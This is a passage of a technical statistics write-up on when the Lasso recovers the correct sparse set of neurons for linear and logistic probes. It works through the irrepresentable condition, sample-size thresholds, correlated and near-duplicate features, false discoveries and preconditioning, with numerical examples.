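We can find out when the Lasso selects the right support by assuming that it does and checking for a contradiction. We write S for the true support and suppose for now that there is no noise.

1. Fit the Lasso using only the neurons in S. If the signs come out right, the optimality conditions give β̂_S = β\*_S − λ Σ_SS⁻¹ sign(β\*_S), where Σ_SS is the matrix of correlations among the true neurons.
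2. The residual is therefore λ X_S Σ_SS⁻¹ sign(β\*_S).
3. Compute the covariance of each irrelevant neuron j with this residual. If it is larger than λ for any of them, the solution from step 1 is not a solution of the full problem.

λ multiplies both sides of the comparison in step 3, so it cancels:

$$\left|\Sigma_{jS}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\,\mathrm{sign}(\beta^*_S)\right|\le 1\quad\text{for every } j\notin S.$$

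This is the irrepresentable condition. Σ_jS lists the correlations between neuron j and each true neuron. Multiplying by Σ_SS⁻¹ accounts for the correlations among the true neurons and gives the coefficients from a regression of neuron j on them. The last factor adds up these coefficients, first flipping the sign of each one whose neuron has a negative true coefficient, so the condition depends on the signs of the true coefficients but not on their sizes.

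For example, suppose two true neurons are uncorrelated and an irrelevant third has a correlation of 0.6 with each. If both true coefficients are positive, the left-hand side is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 and the condition fails. One unit of weight on the third neuron can replace 0.6 units on each true neuron, which adds 1 to the l1 norm and removes 1.2. If the true coefficients have opposite signs, the left-hand side is 0 and the condition holds. Because λ has cancelled out of the condition, no choice of penalty avoids the failure, and neither does more data from the same population.

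Step 1 also assumed that the estimated coefficients have the correct signs. This requires each true coefficient to be large enough to keep its sign after shrinkage by λ Σ_SS⁻¹ sign(β\*_S). This requirement is a minimum-signal condition.

With noise, the condition must hold with some margin. According to *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space* (2009), the weak form is necessary for the Lasso to recover all the signs as n grows, while a sufficient form requires the left-hand side to stay below some constant smaller than 1. Another version ignores the signs and sums the absolute values of the regression coefficients, so it covers every sign pattern. *On Consistency of Signature Using Lasso* (2023) describes this version as slightly stronger than the sign-dependent one.

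Researchers can't check either version directly, because both depend on the true support, which is unknown. *The sparsity and bias of the Lasso selection in high-dimensional linear regression* (2008) notes that this makes it unclear how to verify the condition except through simple bounds on pairwise correlations. These bounds quickly become hard to satisfy as k grows.

### How many examples the Lasso needs

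If all the neurons are independent, the left-hand side of the irrepresentable condition is zero in the population, but in a finite sample every irrelevant neuron is correlated with the residual by chance. The shrinkage leaves a residual with variance of about λ²k, so its sample covariance with an independent neuron has a standard deviation of about λ√(k/n). The largest of d − k such covariances is around √(2 log(d − k)) standard deviations. For it to stay below λ, n must exceed about 2k log(d − k).

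Wainwright (2006), in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, proved that this is essentially the right answer for independent Gaussian columns. The threshold is

$$n=2k\log(d-k)+k+1.$$

(The report's abstract omits the factor k from the first term, but its equation (7) includes it.) If n exceeds the threshold by any fixed percentage, the probability that the Lasso recovers the support and signs approaches one as the problem grows. If n falls short by any fixed percentage, that probability approaches zero whatever the penalty. The positive half has two further requirements:

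- The penalty must be large compared with the noise: λ → 0, but nλ²/log(d − k) → ∞.
- The true coefficients must be large compared with the penalty and with their own estimation error: (λ + √(log k/n))/β_min → 0.

In simulations with 128, 256 and 512 candidates, the success rate rose rapidly from zero around the predicted threshold, and the rise was sharper when there were more candidates.

For 8 true neurons among 16,384, the formula gives 2 × 8 × 9.70 + 9, or about 164 examples. That isn't a safe sample size for a probe, even if its neurons are independent. By the counting argument in the previous section, no method can reliably find 8 neurons with fewer than about 194 examples when signal and noise have equal variance. The Lasso's threshold is lower only because it assumes much stronger coefficients. At 164 examples, accidental correlations with the shrinkage residual already reach λ,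 leaving no margin for noise in Y.

With 320 examples, the Lasso can find the 8 neurons if their coefficients are large enough. Adding the noise to the calculation above gives a minimum λ of about 0.34σ, and each true coefficient must be larger than that, so the 8 neurons must together explain at least about half the variance of Y. With 28,084 independent passages, the minimum λ falls to about 0.026σ, and the Lasso can find coefficients down to roughly 0.035σ. The limit for exhaustive search is about 0.026σ, so with plenty of data and independent neurons, the Lasso does nearly as well.

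Wainwright's result is asymptotic, so it doesn't give a success probability for a particular dataset. Dossal, Chabanol and colleagues (2011), in *Sharp Support Recovery from Noisy Random Measurements by ℓ1 minimization*, give explicit constants for independent Gaussian columns with fewer examples than candidates. They confirm that the Lasso can handle k up to about n/(2 log d), and that above this it fails for most coefficient vectors even without noise. The minimum signal they require is more conservative. For 8 neurons and 1,000 examples, it is about 0.84σ, six times the limit for exhaustive search.

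Dictionary features are zero on most texts, unlike Gaussian columns. *High-dimensional subset recovery in noise* (Omidiran and Wainwright, 2008) sets each entry of a Gaussian matrix to zero at random and finds the same threshold for any fixed share of zeros. The threshold also holds if the share of non-zero entries shrinks slowly as the problem grows. But no method can be sure of recovering the signed support unless the number of examples on which a feature is active, multiplied by β²_min, grows without limit. A feature active on 1% of 1,000 texts gives only 10 examples for estimating its coefficient. The entries in these matrices are also independent, so the result doesn't cover features that tend to be active together.

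### Thresholds for correlated Gaussian neurons

For correlated Gaussian neurons, Wainwright's theorem gives two thresholds in place of one. It multiplies the term 2k log(d − k) by θ_ℓ for guaranteed failure and by θ_u for guaranteed success:

$$\theta_\ell=\frac{\left(\sqrt{C_{\max}}-\sqrt{C_{\max}-1/C_{\max}}\right)^2}{C_{\max}(2-\epsilon)^2},\qquad \theta_u=\frac{C_{\max}}{\epsilon^2\,C_{\min}}.$$

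C_max is an upper bound on the largest eigenvalue of the full correlation matrix, and C_min is a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of the true neurons' correlation matrix. ε is the slack in the stricter irrepresentable condition, which requires each irrelevant neuron's absolute regression coefficients to sum to at most 1 − ε. If the neurons are independent, C_max = C_min = ε = 1, and both multipliers are 1.

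The table gives the thresholds for 8 true neurons among 16,384. In the second row, the neurons are arranged in a line, and the correlation between any two is 0.1 raised to the power of the distance between them. In the third row, all neurons are independent, except that one true neuron has a correlation of 0.99 with an irrelevant one.

| Neurons | Slack ε | Failure below | Success above |
|---|---|---|---|
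| Independent | 1 | 164 | 164 |
| Neighbours correlated at 0.1 | 0.80 | 29 | 370 |
| One near-copy at 0.99 | 0.01 | 10 | 3.1 million |

Correlation mainly widens the range in which the theorem gives no answer. The near-copy barely satisfies the irrepresentable condition, so the slack ε is small, and the upper threshold depends on 1/ε². The figure of 3.1 million is surely too pessimistic, because the formula treats all 16,376 irrelevant neurons as if they were as troublesome as the near-copy, but the theorem gives no smaller figure. If the slack is zero or negative, there is no upper threshold.

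### Good predictions without the right support

The Lasso can predict well when the irrepresentable condition fails. Let Δ = β̂ − β\*, and suppose λ is at least twice the largest covariance between the noise and any neuron. Since β̂ minimises the Lasso objective, its total cannot be higher than that of β\*. Comparing the two totals leads directly to

$$\frac1n\|X\Delta\|_2^2\le 3\lambda\|\beta^*\|_1.$$

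This bound holds for any design matrix, including one with duplicate columns. But λ must be of order σ√(log d/n), so the bound shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, which statisticians call the slow rate. The bound for l0 search in the previous section shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

The Lasso reaches the fast rate under a restricted eigenvalue condition. The same comparison of totals shows that the error is concentrated on the true support: the absolute errors on irrelevant neurons add up to at most three times those on the true neurons. Bickel, Ritov and Tsybakov (2008), in *Simultaneous analysis of Lasso and Dantzig selector*, therefore require X to register only changes of this kind:

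$$\frac{\|X\Delta\|_2}{\sqrt n}\ge\kappa\|\Delta_J\|_2\quad\text{whenever } |J|\le k\ \text{ and }\ \|\Delta_{J^c}\|_1\le 3\|\Delta_J\|_1.$$

Here J is any set of at most k neurons, Δ_J is the part of Δ on that set, and κ must be positive. With λ = Aσ√(log d/n) and A > 2√2, they prove that, with probability at least 1 − d^(1−A²/8),

$$\frac1n\|X\Delta\|_2^2\le\frac{16A^2}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{\sigma^2k\log d}{n}.$$

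They also bound the total absolute coefficient error by (16A/κ²)σk√(log d/n).

With 28,084 passages, 8 equal coefficients, signal and noise of equal variance, and λ = 0.06σ, the slow prediction bound is about 51% of σ² and the fast bound is about 46% in the ideal case of κ = 1. The fast bound is only slightly smaller at this sample size, but four times as many passages would reduce it by three quarters and the slow bound by only half. For a pair of neurons with a correlation of 0.99, κ² is at most 0.01, which raises the fast bound to at least 46 times σ² but leaves the slow bound at 51% of σ².

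A restricted eigenvalue condition limits how many features the Lasso selects, but doesn't guarantee that they are the right ones. Bickel and colleagues bound the number of selected features by 64φ_max k/κ², where φ_max is the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX/n. Even for uncorrelated neurons, this bound allows the Lasso to select 512 neurons when only 8 have nonzero true coefficients. *Lasso-type recovery of sparse representations for high-dimensional data* (2008) shows that when the irrepresentable condition fails, the Lasso cannot select the correct sparsity pattern, but its squared coefficient error can still go to zero.

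Simple checks on the condition are often too strict to be useful. Bickel and colleagues give one that requires every pairwise sample correlation to be below 1/(7k), or 0.018 for 8 neurons. With 16,384 independent Gaussian neurons and 28,084 passages, the largest of the 134 million pairwise correlations would be about 0.035 by chance, so even ideal data would fail it. *On the conditions used to prove oracle results for the Lasso* (2009) concludes that the Lasso predicts and estimates well in more situations than the pairwise conditions suggest.

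### What fast algorithms lose

The guarantee for l0 search does not include the factor 1/κ², so the factor may be avoidable. A duplicated column makes κ zero, but a sparse model can still predict well. The factor might appear in the Lasso bound only because the proof is weak, or the Lasso might do badly where another fast method would do well.

Zhang, Wainwright and Jordan (2014), in *Lower bounds on the performance of polynomial-time algorithms for sparse linear regression*, showed that the loss is real for a large class of fast methods. They recount an earlier result by Foygel and Srebro, who built a design matrix on which the Lasso's prediction error is at least of order 1/√n with only two true features. Their own theorem covers every polynomial-time method that returns at most k non-zero coefficients. For some design matrices, the worst-case prediction error of any such method is at least

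$$\frac{c}{\gamma^2}\,\frac{\sigma^2k^{1-\delta}\log d}{n},$$

where c is a constant, δ can be as close to zero as desired and γ is a restricted eigenvalue constant that corresponds roughly to κ². The proof assumes that NP is not contained in P/poly, a standard conjecture slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. A version of the Lasso that keeps only the k largest coefficients has an upper bound of almost the same form, so it is close to the best that a fast method of this kind can do on these matrices.

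The theorem applies only to methods that return at most k features, so a probe that only has to predict may avoid the theorem's penalty by using more. The theorem also shows only that bad matrices exist, and neural activations may not form one. Raskutti and colleagues found that l0 search needs a weaker condition on X than any under which an l1 method is known to succeed. *Sparse Linear Regression and Lattice Problems* (2024) constructed sparse regression problems from lattice problems, a source of hard problems in cryptography, and proved a lower bound on the regression problems' restricted eigenvalues.

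### False selections among independent neurons

An l1 penalty can select wrong features even when the features are independent. In *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path*, Su, Bogdan and Candès (2015) simulated 1,010 examples with 1,000 independent Gaussian features, 200 of which had a coefficient of 4. The noise had a standard deviation of 1. Ranking the features by their ordinary least-squares coefficients put all 200 true ones first.

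The Lasso did much worse. The Lasso path is the sequence of models produced as λ falls from a large value to zero and features enter. Over 100 simulations, the Lasso selected an average of only 32 true features before the first false one. By the time it had selected all 200 true features, an average of 15% of the selected features were false.

This follows from the signal that shrinkage leaves in the residual. The residual's covariance with an irrelevant feature has a standard deviation of about λ√(k/n), or 0.44λ here, so about 2.5% of the 800 irrelevant features would exceed λ by chance. That would give 20 false selections, and the simulations had around 35. Su and colleagues call the leftover signal "shrinkage noise". A stronger signal doesn't help, because this noise grows with the true coefficients, since detecting larger coefficients early on the path means using a larger λ.

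The theorem assumes that k/d and n/d approach fixed positive values. For each share of true features found, it gives the minimum share of selected features that are false. This minimum holds with or without noise, and for any rule that chooses λ from the data, as long as λ stays above some positive constant. It is calculated for the most favorable coefficient sizes, so most problems have a higher share of false features.

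This is consistent with Wainwright's threshold, which is about 2,900 examples for 200 true features out of 1,000. The simulation had only 1,010. Su and colleagues also tested a sparser problem with 250 examples, 1,000 candidates and 18 true features. Based on the simpler rule k < n/(2 log d), they expected that the Lasso might succeed, but by the time it had found all 18, an average of 13.4% of its selections were false. The full formula gives a threshold of 267 examples, so it correctly predicts that the Lasso would fail with 250.

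The trade-off matters little if 8 neurons account for a label, since 28,084 passages are far above the threshold. It matters more if 3,000 neurons each carry some information, because exact recovery would then take about 60,000 passages. With 28,084 passages, the formula of Su and colleagues implies that at least 1.7% of the selected neurons would be false discoveries when all 3,000 are found. With 10,000 passages, the minimum is 40%. Both figures assume independent Gaussian neurons and very strong signals.

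Su and colleagues show that ranking neurons by each one's covariance with the label also mixes irrelevant neurons in with the true ones, because the other true neurons act as noise in each score. The l0 penalty, which does not shrink coefficients, does better. In the same setting, with equal coefficients and fewer true features than examples, they prove that it finds all the true features and no false ones in the limit of very strong signals.

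### Why tuning for prediction selects too many

Researchers usually choose λ by cross-validation, which fits the model on some of the texts and measures its prediction error on the rest. The λ that predicts best is typically too small to select the right features.

Suppose the 16,384 neurons are exactly uncorrelated in the sample and 8 of them have large coefficients. If λ is measured in units of σ/√n, the standard error of a coefficient, shrinkage adds λ² to the prediction error for each true neuron, which strongly favors a smaller λ. An irrelevant neuron enters once its estimate exceeds λ, but its coefficient starts close to zero and does little harm to the predictions. The expected prediction error is lowest at λ = 2.83, where the Lasso selects all 8 true neurons and about 76 irrelevant ones. At λ = 4.4 it usually selects no irrelevant neurons, but the prediction error is almost twice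 as large.

So a cross-validated Lasso probe with 84 neurons is not evidence that 84 neurons matter, even under ideal conditions. Su and colleagues mention other statisticians' suggestion to use the Lasso to screen variables rather than to select the final model. Screening suits this example well because the 84 neurons include all the relevant ones and exclude more than 99% of the irrelevant ones.

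### Repairing the shrinkage

The simplest fix is to run ordinary least squares on the selected neurons. Dossal and colleagues point out that this removes the bias in the coefficients if the Lasso has found the right support. However, it keeps the false neurons and undoes the shrinkage that kept their coefficients small. Another option is to delete every neuron whose Lasso coefficient falls below a cutoff. In the example above, nearly all of the 76 false coefficients are below 1.5 standard errors, so a cutoff there works if the true coefficients are at least several standard errors above zero.

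The adaptive Lasso changes the penalty itself. It first estimates all the coefficients, often with an ordinary Lasso, and then runs a second Lasso in which neuron j's charge is λw_j, with w_j larger when the first estimate is smaller. A common choice is w_j = 1/|β̂_j|. Repeating the earlier derivation with these weights changes the irrepresentable condition to

$$\left|\Sigma_{jS}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\,\big(w_S\odot\mathrm{sign}(\beta^*_S)\big)\right|\le w_j\quad\text{for every } j\notin S,$$

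where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Take the irrelevant neuron that had a correlation of 0.6 with each of two true neurons. If the first stage estimates the true coefficients as 1 and the irrelevant one as 0.2, the weights are 1, 1 and 5. The left-hand side is still 1.2, but the limit is now 5, and the condition holds easily. The weights also reduce the shrinkage of large coefficients.

All this depends on the first stage. *Model Selection Consistency for Cointegrating Regressions* (2011) notes that the standard results, by Zou and by Huang and colleagues, assume that the first-stage estimates are consistent for the coefficients that are truly zero. The ordinary Lasso can provide such estimates when its coefficient error is small, even if it selects the wrong features. When two neurons are near-copies, though, the first stage may give the larger coefficient to the wrong one, and the second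 stage will then reinforce the mistake.

Non-convex penalties reduce the shrinkage in a single step. The well-known penalties SCAD and MC+ rise like the l1 penalty near zero and then flatten, so they penalize a large coefficient no more than a moderate one. Su and colleagues expect such penalties, if properly tuned, to separate true from false features as the l0 penalty does, but they don't prove it. However, the fitting problem may have several local minima, and an algorithm can stop at the wrong one.

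### What carries over to logistic probes

The optimality conditions are nearly the same for logistic probes. The residual for each text is the label (0 or 1) minus the predicted probability, and its covariance with each selected neuron is again exactly λ in absolute value. The penalty therefore still leaves signal in the residual, and Su and colleagues note that shrinkage noise also affects l1-penalised logistic regression.

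An irrepresentable condition also carries over, but it uses weighted correlations. Near the true coefficients, logistic loss behaves like a squared error in which each text has weight q(1 − q), where q is its predicted probability of being French. A text with q = 0.5 has a weight of 0.25, but one with q = 0.99 has a weight of about 0.01. The condition therefore depends mostly on how neurons correlate on ambiguous texts, where q is near 0.5. Two neurons could be almost uncorrelated over the whole dataset but strongly correlated on mixed-language passages, which would make them hard to tell apart.

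*Factor-Adjusted Regularized Model Selection* (2016) describes Lee and colleagues' general form of the condition, which applies to a broad class of penalised models. According to the paper, the condition is easily violated, and even when it holds, the slack can be so close to zero that it is hard to both select the correct model and estimate it accurately.

The numerical thresholds do not apply directly to logistic probes. The formula 2k log(d − k) + k + 1 is derived for squared error with Gaussian noise, whereas the information in a logistic probe depends on how many texts are ambiguous. If a few neurons separate French from other languages perfectly, the unpenalised logistic coefficients have no finite values, so there is no true β\* to which a minimum-signal condition could apply. A researcher could instead fit the 0/1 label by least squares, but the noise would be neither Gaussian nor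 equally large for every text.

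## What does correlation between features do to the guarantees?

The sample sizes in the last two sections mostly assume independent neurons. A few examples with two or three neurons show how correlation changes those sample sizes. In each example, every neuron has mean 0 and variance 1, and the true model is sparse and linear, so correlation is the only complication.

### When an irrelevant neuron is cheaper than two true ones

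Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, built an irrelevant neuron out of two relevant ones:

$$X_3=\tfrac23X_1+\tfrac23X_2+\tfrac13e,\qquad Y=\beta_1X_1+\beta_2X_2+w.$$

X₁, X₂ and e are independent with variance 1, so X₃ also has variance 1 and a correlation of 2/3 with each true neuron. The true coefficients were 2 and 3 in one simulation and −2 and 3 in the other. The left-hand side of the irrepresentable condition must not exceed 1. It is 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3 when the signs are equal, which violates the condition, and 0 when they are opposite.

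To see why 4/3 is too much, start from the true coefficients (2, 3, 0) and add t units of X₃. Subtracting 2t/3 from each of the other coefficients keeps the predictions almost the same. The l1 penalty changes by

$$\lambda\left(t-\tfrac{2t}{3}-\tfrac{2t}{3}\right)=-\tfrac{\lambda t}{3},$$

so the swap saves λt/3. The predictions change only by te/3, which adds half of its variance, or t²/18, to the Lasso objective. When t is small, t² is much smaller than t, so the saving is larger than the cost. Some amount of X₃ is therefore worth including at every positive λ, and the best amount turns out to be t = 3λ when λ is below 2/3.

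The table gives the exact Lasso solution for a dataset large enough that noise and chance correlations are negligible. The signal has variance 13.

| λ | Coefficient of X₁ | Coefficient of X₂ | Coefficient of X₃ | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10/3 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| 7/3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 7.3 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| 0.01 | 1.97 | 2.97 | 0.03 | 0.0003 |

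X₃ enters first because its covariance with Y is 10/3, compared with 3 for X₂ and 2 for X₁. At λ = 2/3, the Lasso has selected one true neuron and the irrelevant X₃. More data allows a smaller λ, which brings the coefficient of X₃ closer to zero without removing it. At λ = 0.01, the predictions and coefficients are nearly perfect, but the support is still wrong because it includes X₃.

The earlier derivation of the condition left out noise, which can by chance let the Lasso find the true support. In a finite sample, noise gives X₃ a small least-squares coefficient that is equally likely to be positive or negative. If it is negative, the Lasso coefficient of X₃ must pass through zero as λ falls, and the support is correct for a short range of λ. So even someone who already knew the true support and chose λ to match it would succeed in only about half of large datasets.

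When the true coefficients of X₁ and X₂ are −2 and 3, adding t units of X₃ lets the coefficient of X₂ fall by 2t/3 but makes the coefficient of X₁ more negative by the same amount. These two changes cancel in the penalty, so adding X₃ raises it by λt. With enough data and a suitable λ, the Lasso finds the right support.

Best subset selection finds the true pair in both cases. With coefficients 2 and 3, the true pair leaves only noise, while the next best pair, X₂ and X₃, leaves an extra squared error of 0.8 per example. The failure therefore comes from the l1 penalty rather than a lack of information. Zhao and Yu note that methods that compare all subsets, such as the Bayesian information criterion, remain consistent.

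Zhao and Yu tested how often the condition holds by drawing 1,000 random correlation matrices at each of several sizes. With 256 candidate features, 32 of them true and all with positive coefficients, it held for 19.5% of the matrices. With 64 true features, it held for none. The typical correlation between two features in these matrices is only about 0.06, but many weakly correlated true features can together closely approximate a false one. In a separate experiment with 32 candidates and 5 true features, they ran the Lasso 1,000 times on each of 100 designs. The Lasso almost always found the right signs when the condition's left-hand side was below 0.8, and rarely did when it was above 1.3.

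Strong correlation does not always violate the condition. If every pair of neurons has the same correlation r, the left-hand side for k true neurons with positive coefficients is

$$\frac{rk}{1+r(k-1)},$$

which is below 1 for any r below 1. For 8 neurons with r = 0.5, it is 0.89. The condition also holds when neurons are arranged in a line and their correlation decays by a constant factor with each step. What matters is whether an irrelevant neuron resembles a combination of the true neurons more closely than they resemble each other.

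### Near-duplicates

Suppose only one neuron, A, has a nonzero coefficient, and neuron B has correlation ρ with A. The irrepresentable condition requires only that |ρ| be at most 1, so the Lasso is not systematically biased toward B. But the two neurons can be very hard to tell apart.

The best prediction of A from B is ρB, which leaves a variance of 1 − ρ². If A has coefficient β, replacing it with B therefore raises the expected squared error by only

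$$\beta^2(1-\rho^2).$$

Suppose neurons A and B each have variance 1 and correlation ρ, and a probe's target is β times A's activation plus independent noise of variance σ². Replacing A with B and refitting the probe raises its expected squared error by β²(1 − ρ²), whereas replacing A with an unrelated neuron raises it by β². Showing that A is needed in addition to B therefore takes 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many examples as it would if the two were uncorrelated. The same factor appears in ordinary regression on both neurons with n examples, where the variance of A's estimated coefficient is σ²/(n(1 − ρ²)).

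The table applies this to the 28,084 parliamentary passages. The last column is for the case where the true coefficient is 0.1σ and the researcher knows that exactly one of the two neurons matters but has to choose which.

| Correlation ρ | Factor 1/(1 − ρ²) | Equivalent number of passages with independent neurons | Chance of choosing the wrong neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 28,084 | Near zero |
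| 0.9 | 5.3 | 5,336 | 0.01% |
| 0.99 | 50 | 559 | 12% |
| 0.999 | 500 | 56 | 35% |

These error rates apply to l0 search, which chooses the neuron that fits better, and to the Lasso's first selection, which is the neuron with the largest covariance with the label. No other method can do better both when A is the true neuron and when B is, even if it is given β. The two possible signals, βA and βB, are only β√(2n(1 − ρ)) apart, and noise can easily hide that difference. The number of examples needed to choose between the two neurons grows in proportion to 1/(1 − ρ), which is up to twice the factor in the table.

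The chance of at least one wrong choice grows with the number of neurons selected. Suppose each of 8 true neurons has a near-copy correlated with it at 0.99, the pairs are independent of each other, and every true coefficient is 0.1σ. Only one of the 256 ways to choose one neuron from each pair is entirely correct, and the chance of choosing it is about 37%. Even a list with all 8 wrong would lose only 2% of the signal's variance. A researcher can avoid these errors by reporting "A or B" for each pair, if that is specific enough.

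### A true neuron with no correlation to the label

Correlation can also hide a true neuron completely from methods that score neurons one at a time. If X₁ and X₂ have a correlation of ρ, the covariance between X₂ and the label is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_2,Y)=\beta_2+\rho\beta_1.$$

This is zero when β₂ = −ρβ₁, even though X₂ is in the true support. Statisticians call this suppression.

For example, suppose X₁ responds to French and, much more strongly, to proper names, while X₂ responds only to proper names, which are equally common in every language. Subtracting 0.9X₂ from X₁ removes the names and leaves the French signal. With correlation ρ = 0.9 and coefficients β₁ = 1 and β₂ = −0.9, X₂ is useless for detecting French on its own, but adding it to X₁ raises the share of the signal's variance explained from 19% to 100%.

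Ranking neurons by correlation or mean difference misses X₂ however many passages there are. Its score depends only on chance, so if the other candidates are also unrelated to the label, X₂ has about a 0.2% chance of ranking in the top 32 of 16,384. Gao and Aragam's warning about scoring dependent features one at a time applies here. However, a researcher who wants a list of neurons that respond to French may prefer to leave X₂ out, since it belongs in the true support only because the probe needs it to correct X₁.

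Best subset selection can find X₂, because leaving X₂ out raises the squared error by β₂²(1 − ρ²). It needs about 5 times as many examples to find X₂ as to find an independent neuron with the same coefficient.

The Lasso can also find X₂, but it needs more examples. If X₂ were independent of the other neurons, it would enter once λ fell below 0.9. With suppression, X₁ enters alone at λ = 0.19. As X₁'s coefficient grows, X₂ becomes negatively correlated with the residual and enters at λ = 0.09. The smallest λ that keeps out irrelevant neurons is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples, so making λ ten times smaller takes about 100 times as many examples.

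### What correlation leaves intact

In the example with X₃, the Lasso's predictions and coefficients approached the truth although its support was always wrong. Both kinds of accuracy depend on a restricted eigenvalue condition, which is much weaker than the irrepresentable condition. The smallest eigenvalue of the example's correlation matrix is 0.057, which is low but positive, so any change in the coefficients changes the predictions.

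Many correlated designs satisfy the restricted eigenvalue condition. Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2010), in *Restricted Eigenvalue Properties for Correlated Gaussian Designs*, prove this for independent Gaussian rows with any correlation matrix Σ. For neurons with variance 1, with probability at least 1 − c′exp(−cn), every vector v satisfies

$$\frac{\|Xv\|_2}{\sqrt n}\ \ge\ \frac14\|\Sigma^{1/2}v\|_2-9\sqrt{\frac{\log d}{n}}\,\|v\|_1.$$

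The left-hand side is the size of v's predictions on the sample, and ‖Σ^(1/2)v‖₂ is their size in the population. The subtracted term accounts for chance variation in the sample, and it is small if v is concentrated on a few neurons. The Lasso's coefficient error is concentrated in this way, since its l1 norm is at most 4√k times its l2 norm. So if the population satisfies the condition with constant γ, the sample satisfies it with constant γ/8 once n exceeds a multiple of k log(d)/γ². The Lasso then reaches the minimax rate for coefficient error up to a factor that depends on γ.

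When every pair of neurons has a correlation of 0.5, the smallest eigenvalue of Σ is 0.5, however many neurons there are. The same neurons fail an older condition, the restricted isometry property, which requires every small set of columns to be nearly perpendicular, so that the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the set's correlation matrix are almost equal. For 8 of these neurons, the largest eigenvalue is 9 times the smallest. Raskutti and colleagues show that the restricted eigenvalue condition can hold even if Σ is singular, as long as the combinations with zero variance involve many neurons.

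The constants in the theorem are loose, as the paper notes. For 8 true neurons among 16,384, the theorem guarantees a positive restricted eigenvalue only with more than about 1.6 million examples, even if the neurons are independent. The theorem is therefore more useful as evidence that guarantees can hold when features are correlated than as a way to choose a sample size.

*A Unified Framework for High-Dimensional Analysis of M-Estimators with Decomposable Regularizers* (2010) notes that Rudelson and Zhou extended these guarantees from Gaussian features to dependent sub-Gaussian ones, whose tails are no heavier than a bell curve's. Verifying the condition directly for a particular dataset is computationally difficult, according to *Linear Functional Testing with General Loadings in Sparse Regression* (2026), so researchers usually have to infer it from assumptions about the population.

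Features that are nearly copies of each other can still make the restricted eigenvalue tiny, as in the earlier example with a correlation of 0.99. A tiny eigenvalue makes the guarantee for coefficients very weak, but it doesn't affect the slow-rate bound on prediction error.

### Changing the basis before running the Lasso

The ordinary Lasso fails on some problems with correlated features that become easy after a change of variables. *On the Power of Preconditioning in Sparse Linear Regression* (Kelner, Koehler and colleagues, 2021) studies features that form a random walk, where each feature equals the previous one plus an independent Gaussian step. Neighbouring features late in the walk are almost identical.

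For some labels with as few as two true features, the Lasso provably needs at least on the order of √d examples to recover the coefficients exactly, even without noise. Rescaling the features to have equal variance does not help. In one simulation, there were 32,768 features and the label was three times the difference between the last two. The second-to-last feature is in the true support but has zero covariance with the label, which is an extreme case of suppression.

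Their remedy, preconditioning, replaces the penalty ‖β‖₁ with ‖Sᵀβ‖₁ for a suitable matrix S. For the random walk, this amounts to two changes of variables:

1. Replace each feature with its difference from the previous one, which recovers the independent steps. This removes the correlation but can destroy sparsity. For example, a label that depends only on the 100th feature depends equally on all of the first 100 steps.
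2. Describe the coefficients of the steps with Haar wavelets, which are simple patterns that take one value on one block of steps and the opposite value on the next. The coefficients are constant except for at most k jumps, and each jump affects only about 16 of the 32,768 wavelets, so the problem is sparse again.

The Lasso with this penalty needs on the order of k log³ d examples. With 32,768 features and k = 2, that expression is about 2,200, while √d is 181, so the theorems alone do not show an advantage at this size. In the simulation, however, the preconditioned method recovered the coefficients with far fewer examples than the ordinary one.

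Kelner and colleagues extend the method to other Gaussian features by using their dependency graph, which connects two features if they remain correlated once all the others are known. The number of examples needed depends on the graph's treewidth, which measures how far it is from being a tree. The random walk's graph is a single path, so its treewidth is 1. For treewidth t, the method needs on the order of kt log³ d examples, up to a small factor in t. A researcher needs to know only the graph to construct S.

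There is also a proven limit to what preconditioning can do. For every graph of treewidth t, there are Gaussian features for which no choice of S lets the Lasso succeed with fewer than about t^(1/20) examples. This bound is tiny, though, since t^(1/20) is only 1.6 when t is 16,384.

It is unclear whether preconditioning would help with probes. Every neuron in an MLP layer takes its input from the same residual stream, so there is no obvious reason to expect the graph to have low treewidth. With noisy labels, the guarantee is for prediction error, and the new penalty favours coefficients that are sparse after the change of variables, which may not give a short list of neurons.

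### Is there a better fast method?

Preconditioning solves some of the cases that are hard for the Lasso, so another fast algorithm might solve the rest. The earlier lower bound by Zhang, Wainwright and Jordan showed that no fast algorithm returning at most k features can solve them all, but the proof relies on specially constructed matrices.

In 2024, *Sparse Linear Regression and Lattice Problems* gave evidence that whole distributions of sparse regression problems are hard. A lattice is the set of all whole-number combinations of some basis vectors, and the task is to find the lattice point near a given point. Cryptographers believe this is hard when the basis vectors are nearly dependent, and they base encryption schemes on such problems. The paper turns a version in which every coefficient is 1 or −1 into a sparse regression. It divides the unknown signs into k blocks and creates one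 column for every possible pattern of signs in each block, so choosing one column per block determines all the signs.

When a lattice problem is turned into a regression, its nearly dependent basis vectors become strongly correlated columns. The standard bound on the Lasso's prediction error is proportional to 1/ζ², where ζ is a restricted eigenvalue constant. A fast method whose error grew more slowly than 1/ζ would solve these lattice problems better than the standard rounding method. The regressions contain enough information to identify the answer, so the difficulty is purely computational. Most rows of the design matrix are independent Gaussian draws, so it is more like ordinary data than a fully hand-built matrix would be.

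Hard cases may still be rare. Chandrasekaran, Meka and Stavropoulos (2025), in *Sparse Linear Regression is Easy on Random Supports*, allow almost any design matrix but assume that the k true features are a uniformly random subset. Their algorithm finds a change of variables in which a small known set of coefficients may be large and the remaining coefficients have a small l1 norm. It uses ordinary least squares for the first group and an l1 constraint for the second. Up to constants, it achieves prediction error ε on all but a fraction δ of supports with

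$$n\ \approx\ \frac{\sigma^2k^4(\log\log\kappa)^2\log d}{\varepsilon^2\,\delta}$$

examples. Here κ measures how large a k-sparse coefficient vector can be if its predictions have variance 1. Because κ appears only inside a double logarithm, even extreme correlation has little effect.

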